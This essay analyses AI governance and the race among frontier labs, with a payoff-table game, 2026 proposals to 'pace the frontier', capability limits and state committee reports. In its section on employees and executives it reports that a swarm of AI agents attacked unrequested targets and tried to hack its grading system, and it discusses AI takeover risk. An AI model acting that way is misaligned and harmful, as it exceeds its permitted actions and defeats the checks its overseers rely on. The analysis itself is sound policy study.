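*The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is typical of the rhetoric. It presents ten scenarios of AI's future, concludes that the window for shaping the outcome "is rapidly narrowing", and calls for immediate, coordinated action. It complains that the European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act and that amending it will be difficult, but also warns that the EU's efforts risk being premature and could lock institutions into the wrong approach. A law can be both late and premature if the technology changes while legislators are still debating rules for an earlier version. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and urging legislators to hurry doesn't resolve it.

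In June 2026, five months after *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei wrote that AI can go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress may take to pass a law. He cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain Anthropic's own choices. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take, so it feared that detailed rules would miss them. It instead supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He now considers the risks "clearly here" and wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

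Transparency was a good choice by Collingridge's standard, since it costs little, is easy to change and produces the missing information. But Amodei thinks binding rules carried a high risk of failure in 2024, and he worries that policymakers' actions by mid-2026 were already "at least a year out of step" with AI. Taken literally, these dates mean that the right time for binding rules lasted about a year and fell somewhere in 2025, when Anthropic was still campaigning for transparency. A legislature that needs several years to pass a law could have acted in that period only by starting work before it knew what the law should contain.

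Amodei also describes a "unique window of opportunity", but he means a political one, which opened because AI had become powerful enough to alarm people. He thinks visible risks, early economic disruption and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. The window the Centre's researchers describe is technological, and it narrows as companies deploy more AI. The same progress can therefore close their window while opening his. The Centre's researchers partly acknowledge this when they suggest that serious international cooperation may become possible only after a major incident.

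To make a closing-window claim testable, the person making it has to name an option that governments are about to lose, say roughly when they will lose it, and describe what still having it would look like. The claim about published weights is testable because the option is recall, the loss comes at publication, and a single successful recall would refute it. "By 2028 no government will be able to make AI companies submit to testing before release" would also be testable, since a government that did so in 2029 would prove it false. Neither the Centre's researchers nor Amodei offers anything so definite. Their warnings will look right if things go badly, and they can explain a good outcome by crediting the people who listened or saying that the window is still closing.

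Joy's warning from 2000 shows how long such a claim can stay that way. A reply to him in *The Invisible Future* quotes his fear that this was "the last chance to assert control", and objects that his view of the future leaves out the many ways societies respond to a threat. Governments have continued to regulate biotechnology and computing in the quarter of a century since his warning, which counts against Joy. But he could answer, consistently with that warning, that the decisive moment passed without anyone noticing.

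A vague warning can still be true, even after earlier false alarms. A more modest claim is that each year of delay tends to make a rule more expensive to impose. The example of the agents supports this claim, and researchers could test it by comparing what companies pay to comply with early and late rules. It is a reason to act quickly, but not to think that one particular year decides everything.

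### The letter that asked for six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the best-known attempt to turn urgency into a specific request. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter that March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. OpenAI had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories answered, "That point is now." They asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, publicly and verifiably, for at least six months, and they wanted governments to impose the pause if companies did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

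The letter's last paragraph also presents the promise, describing a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of existing systems while society adapts. This applies separability to timing, by keeping the systems that already exist and delaying later ones.

No laboratory paused in response to the letter. By September, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), voters were telling pollsters about their fears, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain was preparing the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. Axios gives the letter some of the credit, probably rightly, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming people anyway, and the European Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier.

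Some of the people behind the letter never expected a pause. Elon Musk, who signed it, said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" and had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By that measure he succeeded. But a deadline that its own promoters don't believe in gives people a reason to discount the next one. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter had damaged its supporters' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

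Even if everyone had agreed to a six-month pause, it would have ended before the rules were ready. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) conceded that the new institutions the institute wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also said that the pause was too short for other countries to catch up. The institute hoped the pause would build political will, and pointed to the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference. That precedent is encouraging, but the biologists were a small community that depended largely on public funds.

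The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes two ways a short pause could do harm. Chips would keep improving, so companies might make one large jump when the pause ended, instead of several small steps whose faults they could find and fix. If only some developers paused, they would also use up any lead they had over the rest. The worry about a jump is an argument from corrigibility, used here against delay, and it is strongest if nobody does anything useful during the pause.

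Later events don't settle whether the signatories were right. Companies trained much more powerful models without the catastrophe that some signatories feared, but the signatories had asked for confidence that such systems were safe and had not predicted a disaster by any date. There is fairly good evidence that governments could still act. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, according to Fortune (2026). But the means to carry out a general pause were still missing. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, and staff at several AI companies wrote in July that the tools to pace frontier AI did not yet exist. Governments could have begun building those tools in 2023 without first deciding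 whether to use them.

### Governing before the facts are in

Preparation of this kind is roughly what the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, means by "anticipatory governance". *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) divides it into five elements: governments agree on values to guide development, gather "strategic intelligence" about what may be coming, involve the people affected, keep regulation agile and cooperate with other countries. Strategic intelligence includes a public database of AI incidents, which may reveal a pattern of harm while it is still small, and exercises in which experts work through possible futures. The main example of agile regulation is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new product for a limited time while officials supervise and learn which rules need changing.

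One reason to work this way is speed. A participant quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, complained that one international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years to write. If a government begins only after the harm is obvious, those years add to the delay.

Most of the OECD's tools address the information problem and do much less about power. A minister can learn from an incident database that agents are causing accidents, but the database can't make companies redesign those agents. Genus and Stirling make a related criticism of "responsible innovation", a similar movement in research policy. They warn that its supporters can end up discussing how to introduce the technology that powerful organizations have already chosen, and spend less time on whether to choose another.

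Critics' first objection to early action is that it means acting on guesses. Lazar, who favours early action, cites two predictions that turned out to be far too simple: that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers, and that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions. He proposes that researchers give up unconditional forecasts and instead consider systems that could plausibly develop from existing ones, assume present laws and markets, and ask which features would make harm more likely. He thinks this is most worthwhile when progress is fast, the gap between research and wide use is short, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some way to influence them. He admits that Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, dispute that the gap is short, but replies that a software company can send a new model to millions of people overnight.

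Lazar cites the history of biased algorithms as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers warned early that automated decisions could discriminate against minorities and showed how to reduce the bias, and the harm has been smaller than their warnings suggested. He credits the warnings and may be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than suggested if the warnings had been exaggerated, and he doesn't show how to tell which explanation is correct. Anyone who claims that early action worked faces the same difficulty.

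Another objection is that planning for powerful AI helps companies advertise it. Some critics made this objection to the pause letter, accusing its signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. Lazar replies that a claim about what would follow if agents became reliable cannot plausibly feed hype. This is too optimistic, since headline writers tend to drop the "if". He argues more convincingly that shouting "hype" doesn't refute progress that people can observe. The objection was much weaker by 2026, because AI had gained many of the abilities that sounded like marketing in 2023.

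The fear of locking in bad rules is harder to answer. Amodei reports that, in Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, a rigid list of requirements is likely to put 95 percent of the effort into items that turn out to matter little, while leaving out some of the largest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in weeks, but a legislature may leave a mistake in place for years. Parson accepts that early controls will often be wrong and wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn.

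Rules that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken. Biden issued Executive Order 14110 without waiting for Congress, and Trump revoked it the same way fifteen months later. A company that dislikes a rule can lobby at every review, and it will usually have more lawyers than the people the rule protects. Parson adds that if rules have to change as fast as the technology, elected legislators cannot write all the details, and technical officials would have to decide more of them, including which systems the law covers. He calls this a real, though incremental, shift of authority from democratic bodies to technocratic ones, but he would accept it because the alternatives he sees are ineffective regulation and broad prohibitions.

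## Who steers, and what competition rewards

Parson would trust fast-changing rules to the technical officials who would have to write them, while people who use the promise-and-peril framing usually just say "we". The people included in that "we" want different things. Claim 6, that some actor can do the steering, holds only if they can agree on a course and keep to it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, acknowledge some of this in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026). They look at AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses. Commercially, they write, competition drives progress and gives people choice, and nationally, countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Both are reasons to build quickly, yet the essay's main proposal is to limit how capable AI may become.

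The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks interests of this kind will defeat most attempts to control AI. He made this argument in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written for Just Security while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Companies therefore have the most power over AI, and a strong incentive to release more capable models with few restrictions. Governments could restrain them but worry that strict rules will drive the industry abroad. Chesterman thinks the tragedy is that the people who most want AI regulated have the least power to regulate it.

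This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An invented example shows when competition creates this problem and when it doesn't.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable models, must each choose between pacing and racing. A lab that paces develops new models slowly enough for its safety work to keep up. If both pace, they share the market and each gets 3, in arbitrary units. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both race, they spend more and neither gets ahead, so each gets 2.

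Each lab that races also adds a probability *q* of a disaster that lowers both labs' results by 10. The table shows Lab A's expected result.

| | No danger | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only Lab A races | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only Lab B races | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 1 | −2 |

At 5 percent, Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. If B paces, A gets 3.5 by racing instead of 3 by pacing, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0.5. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paced. Neither has made a mistake. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

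At 20 percent, pacing is again best for each lab, whatever the other does. Racing always gains a lab one extra unit (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), but the danger it adds brings the lab an expected loss of 10*q*. The gain and the loss are equal when *q* is 10 percent. Above that, a selfish lab slows down even without a treaty or regulator.

Which game the labs are in therefore depends on how dangerous they believe AI is. Warnings are useful because a lab that comes to believe *q* is 15 percent will slow down out of self-interest. But people in the field disagree enormously about the danger. Andreessen thinks the risks are minimal. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he called for a pause. If Lab A puts *q* at 5 percent and Lab B puts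 it at 15, A races while B slows down, and A takes the lead. The less worried lab then sets the speed, even though it may have underestimated the danger.

The labs in this game also count only their own losses. If each racing lab adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000 to the rest of the world, it adds an expected loss of 50 to everyone else, and both labs still race. Kolt made the same point about a single developer. Competition makes the problem harder to fix, because a lab that did care about outsiders would lose ground to one that didn't.

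The game changes again if one reckless lab is enough to create all of the danger and a second adds nothing. With *q* at 20 percent, A still does better by pacing if B paces (3 against 2). But if B races, the danger exists whatever A does, and A gets 0 by racing and −1 by pacing, so A should do whatever it expects B to do. Both labs can therefore end up racing even if they agree that racing is disastrous, because neither trusts the other to pace.

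Anthropic has made roughly this argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes critics who recall the company's earlier position that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. Whether this is a good argument depends on where the danger comes from. If a lab's own agents might escape, stopping makes the world safer whatever its rivals do, but stopping may not help if the lab mainly fears what the winner of the race will build.

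### What the game leaves out

Real labs choose again with every model, not just once as in the game, and that can help them cooperate. Suppose each lab paces until the other races, and then races forever. At 5 percent, a lab that breaks the arrangement gains 0.5 once and loses 2 in every later round. The arrangement holds if both labs can see what the other is doing and value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. It fails if the first lab to automate AI research wins for good, because there would be no later round in which to punish it.

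Governments can also change the payoffs. At 5 percent, racing brings only 0.5 more than pacing, so an expected penalty slightly above 0.5 would deter it. If inspectors caught only half of the labs that raced, the penalty would have to be above 1. Customers and staff could have the same effect by preferring careful labs.

Some omissions make the game too optimistic. In reality there are more than two labs, some of them in rival countries, and five rivals are harder to watch than one. The labs also start level in the game, whereas in reality one is ahead and would benefit more than the others from a general slowdown, which would preserve its lead. The game also leaves out the public, which buys the products and would bear most of the harm from any disaster. Customers may even gain from a race between labs, through lower prices and earlier benefits, so an agreement that is good for both labs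 isn't necessarily good for everyone else.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and disaster is more likely the fewer precautions it took. They found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much each would mind another team winning. It grows most when risk-taking affects who wins more than skill does.

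The model's most surprising result is that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. One possible explanation is that a team that knows a rival is just behind it will drop precautions to stay ahead, while a team that can't tell where it stands gains less from doing so. But the model doesn't let teams make agreements and check that others are keeping them, which would require information.

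### Employees and executives ask for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. According to the statement, competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not yet ask anyone to do so.

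The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. If each lab will pace its work only when it expects the others to, each has to know that its rivals are worried too. The statement later reached 1,386 signatories. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever supported the request but warned that it "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

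Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

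He had thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps, and they correspond fairly well to the difficulties in the game:

- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its own staff, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
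- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that they would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

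Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and left the other two steps to industry and governments. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells most of the chips on which labs train their models, so his position fits his company's interests, though he may hold it for other reasons.

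Agreement of this sort is weak evidence, because a lab would welcome a general slowdown whether it meant to pace itself or hoped to carry on while its rivals slowed down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) raised a related doubt about Amodei, who proposed the slowdown. Karpf agreed with him that commercial incentives are producing a race to the bottom, and added that "Amodei's company is currently winning that AI race". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf concluded that people should take Amodei's warning seriously enough to stop leaving him so much power.

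The White House's first response left that power where it was. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Unless it does, the accord adds no penalty for breaking it, and a company that does so risks mainly embarrassment.

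### What the delays delayed

Some companies did pause or delay model training despite the competition. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost" (The Rupture Brief, 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from its capabilities teams to safety work.

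The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tried to estimate how much time this would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median of 2 to 3 days. The gain is much less than six weeks because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime with the models they already have, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned. Lifland thinks the figure is a slight underestimate, but even a delay several times longer would be very short.

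Amodei announced the postponement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposed a different way to slow AI development. After training a much more capable model, a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Two analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of such waits.

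| Measure | Estimated delay (medians, Lifland) | Estimated delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months (for a 60 to 90-day wait) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They note that the delay is far shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. The two sets of estimates agree well, but they use the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that his figures are very uncertain.

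In a reply to the September essay, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the labs to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the proposed speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

The estimates measure only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive, though, and Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment. If 100 more engineers make it much harder to steal the company's models, the delay was worth having even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. People should therefore judge the delay as safety work, since it is poor evidence that a lab can slow the race alone.

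Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay. Perhaps shareholders think caution is good for business, which would weaken the claim that markets force labs to race. Or they may have noticed that the delay cost the company very little.

### Racing to the top

In the November essay, Amodei theorizes that caution can start a "Race to the Top", in which a careful lab attracts staff and customers and its rivals copy it to compete. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the game, the careful lab's advantage is a bonus for pacing. At 5 percent, a bonus of just over 0.5 would be enough to make both labs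 pace.

The spread of outside evaluators fits the theory. Anthropic had evaluators from METR working inside the company by October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in mid-November. But outside evaluation slows a lab only a little, while a lab that waits before using its best model loses some of its lead. A bonus large enough to spread outside evaluation may therefore be far too small to persuade labs to wait.

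Amodei also concedes that a lab sets a stronger example when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this concession reveals the problem with Anthropic's strategy. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which draws others into both races, and he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". His criticism has force if rivals copy Anthropic's speed more readily than its care. Nobody has measured which they copy more, and measuring it would be hard because no one can observe the industry without Anthropic.

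In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as America's lead allowed.

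Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long safety research will take. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and hopes for a year or two. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the US alone could not be enough. If Lifland is right, the American labs cannot solve the problem among themselves however well they cooperate, because China is also competing.

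### A limit that rivals could share

Altman and Brockman proposed a common rule with two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that rises only after a lab has proved its safeguards would stop a lab that couldn't prove them. But that works only if someone outside the lab judges the proof, and according to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier.

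The labs would also need a way to measure how close they are to a limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. OpenAI calculates it on some of its own code kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's "loss", and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, at which point its models began solving open mathematical problems. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the correct next fragment of text rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

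Kaplan (2026) answered Altman and Brockman's essay four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss over time and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities that Anthropic uses. Each lab also tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the numbers directly, and a lab could game them.

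Kaplan's most serious objection is that if labs may not go beyond a certain loss, they will compete by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Something similar happened after 1922, when the leading naval powers limited their battleships by treaty and then competed in building heavy cruisers. The objection is a reason to limit several things at once, or to limit what a finished model can do. It is a weak reason to avoid limits, and Kaplan doesn't use it to argue against them.

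*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The July statement appeared during the fastest progress on this measure since GPT-3.5. Labs had planned much of that work before anyone promised to slow down, so the acceleration doesn't prove that the promises were empty, but it does show how much the promises would have to change.

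Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such openness is dangerous because a rival that learns it is close behind may skimp on safety. But without openness, no lab could tell whether another was keeping to an agreed limit. Openness is therefore most useful if an agreement follows soon, and none had by early December.

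### Sacks, Trump and Xi

The November essay also outlines legislation for frontier labs. It adds risk assessments, embedded evaluators and the waiting period to the outside testing and blocking power that Amodei had called for in June. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often by keeping out competitors. Chesterman had made a milder charge years earlier, writing that large companies ask for regulation at least partly to strengthen their position and raise rivals' costs.

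The charge is plausible on some points. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for audits far more easily than a newcomer, and a general speed limit would help whichever lab was ahead. Other parts of the plan are hard to explain this way. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that comply with the rules to stay liable for harm they cause carelessly. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally seek the opposite on both. A rule can also benefit Anthropic and still be good. The charge is a reason to have people without a stake in the company write the details of the rules.

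Whatever Congress does, American law can't bind Chinese labs. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, and Amodei welcomed the channel. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

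A hotline is useful even between governments that are racing, since neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. It is therefore weak evidence that they would slow down. Unwritten guardrails are even weaker evidence, because neither side could accuse the other of breaking them.

On balance, the events of 2026 support limited optimism. The labs' beliefs about the danger changed after the summer's incidents, several labs made some sacrifices, and rivals with strong reasons to hide their progress published it, which is hard to explain by incentives alone. But each step either required little sacrifice, was easy to reverse or was easy for others to match, and a lab that wanted to be more careful without losing the race would also choose steps like these. A shared limit that stopped a lab from training a model it wanted to train, while its rivals went ahead, would be far better evidence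 that the labs can coordinate, but no limit had yet done this. In October, after Altman had taken his staff through three proposals, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Limits on the government

A government could change the outcome of the game by penalizing racing, but it has interests of its own. It may want the most powerful models for its army, dislike a particular company, or care more about beating another country than about safety. Any government with enough power to steer AI could also steer it badly, so putting one in charge of claim 6 still leaves open whether the people who run it are the "we" in that claim.

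The US government used some of this power in June 2026, when it made Anthropic suspend two models under export controls. Parekh recounts that it then restricted OpenAI's best models too. The speed of these actions could encourage supporters of a slowdown. But Congress wrote those controls to regulate sales of sensitive goods abroad, and a Lawfare analysis that October called the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Without that information, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials were applying the same standard to every company.

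In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers speech that the US Constitution protects. For example, hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and an official who can block a model for safety reasons without explaining them could also block it because of its answers, or hint that he might. The company would then have a strong reason to change the answers before he acted.

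Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of a model and its training or use inside a company, but only through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts the process, because he thinks the science of assessing risk is still so poor that contested judgements are unavoidable. He would still prefer government decisions to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Both can be right, because a law can require officials to write down their reasons even if they have to guess whether a model is dangerous.

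Such a law could let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after perhaps 30 days unless the agency defended it before a judge. The judge could review secret evidence about a model's ability to attack networks without making it public. An independent agency with a fixed budget would be harder for a president to use against a company they disliked, and a public record of every order would show whether one lab received more of them than its rivals. Each of these protections slows the government somewhat or gives companies more chances to resist, and companies with good lawyers would use them. The government would still keep most of the speed of an emergency order, because the court review comes after the training run has stopped.

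## The framing in government documents and news coverage

State legislatures write much of American AI law. They had passed one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Many states first appointed a committee to study the technology, and these committees had to apply the promise-and-peril framing to specific areas such as hospitals, schools and farms. Migineishvili and colleagues found AI committees in 31 states and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published one.

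Nearly all the committees adopted the framing. Fifteen of the 18 made responsible governance a condition of AI's benefits. Arkansas's committee, for example, expected AI to bring benefits only "when done safely and correctly". Eleven gave economic growth as a reason for their work, and ten wanted to improve government services.

To find out whether the committees paid equal attention to benefits and risks, the researchers scored each report separately for benefits and risks in nine areas, including health, education, government services and agriculture. A report got 0 if the committee did not mention the benefits or risks in that area, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them substantively, for instance in a section of their own or with several examples. Because the reports ran from 5 to 100 pages, the researchers also gave a 2 to short reports in which the committee had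 clearly treated the topic as important.

With 18 reports, the highest possible total in each area was 36. The benefits of AI in government services scored 30, or 83 percent of the maximum, and the risks scored 21, or 58 percent. In health, the benefits scored 23 and the risks 17. In agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk. These percentages are not shares of states, because a total of 30 could mean that 15 committees discussed the benefits at length and three ignored them, or that 12 discussed them at length and six in passing.

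The scores probably exaggerate the imbalance, because committees tended to describe benefits area by area and risks in general terms. A chapter on biased software that named no particular area would have added little to the risk scores. But the lack of detail about risks still matters in practice, because a hospital manager who reads that AI can detect diseases early, and elsewhere that AI can be biased, learns little about what to check before buying it.

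### The risks that state committees left out

Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 research documents into 24 categories. For each category, they calculated what share of the documents and what share of the state reports mentioned it.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
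| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The committees took discrimination about as seriously as the researchers did, and paid more attention to systems that work badly for some groups. But none of them discussed whether AI might pursue its own goals, which is the central danger in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and one the Bletchley signatories had acknowledged. The "peril" in these reports is therefore much smaller than in the Bletchley Declaration, though both reach nearly the same conclusion, that AI should be adopted responsibly.

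This is partly a sensible division of labour, since a state can regulate hiring software but can do little about the aims of a superintelligence. That is a weaker reason for neglecting cyberattacks and weapons, which only three committees mentioned, because state agencies and hospitals are obvious targets for hackers. Most of the committees also wrote between 2023 and 2025, before the incidents of 2026 made loss of control harder to dismiss.

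The state reports also largely left out the possibility of slowing or refusing AI, which is good evidence for Kaminski's prediction that risk regulation in general would do so. Some committees used the shortage of time to argue for adopting AI sooner. New Jersey's committee considered waiting until people understood generative AI better, but decided that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Biden and the Bletchley signatories had used the same urgency to argue for safeguards.

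The choice of experts may explain some of this. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Companies that sell AI have little reason to suggest that a state not use it. The committees' remedies were also often vague. One advised its state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI", and Vermont's recommended no new regulations.

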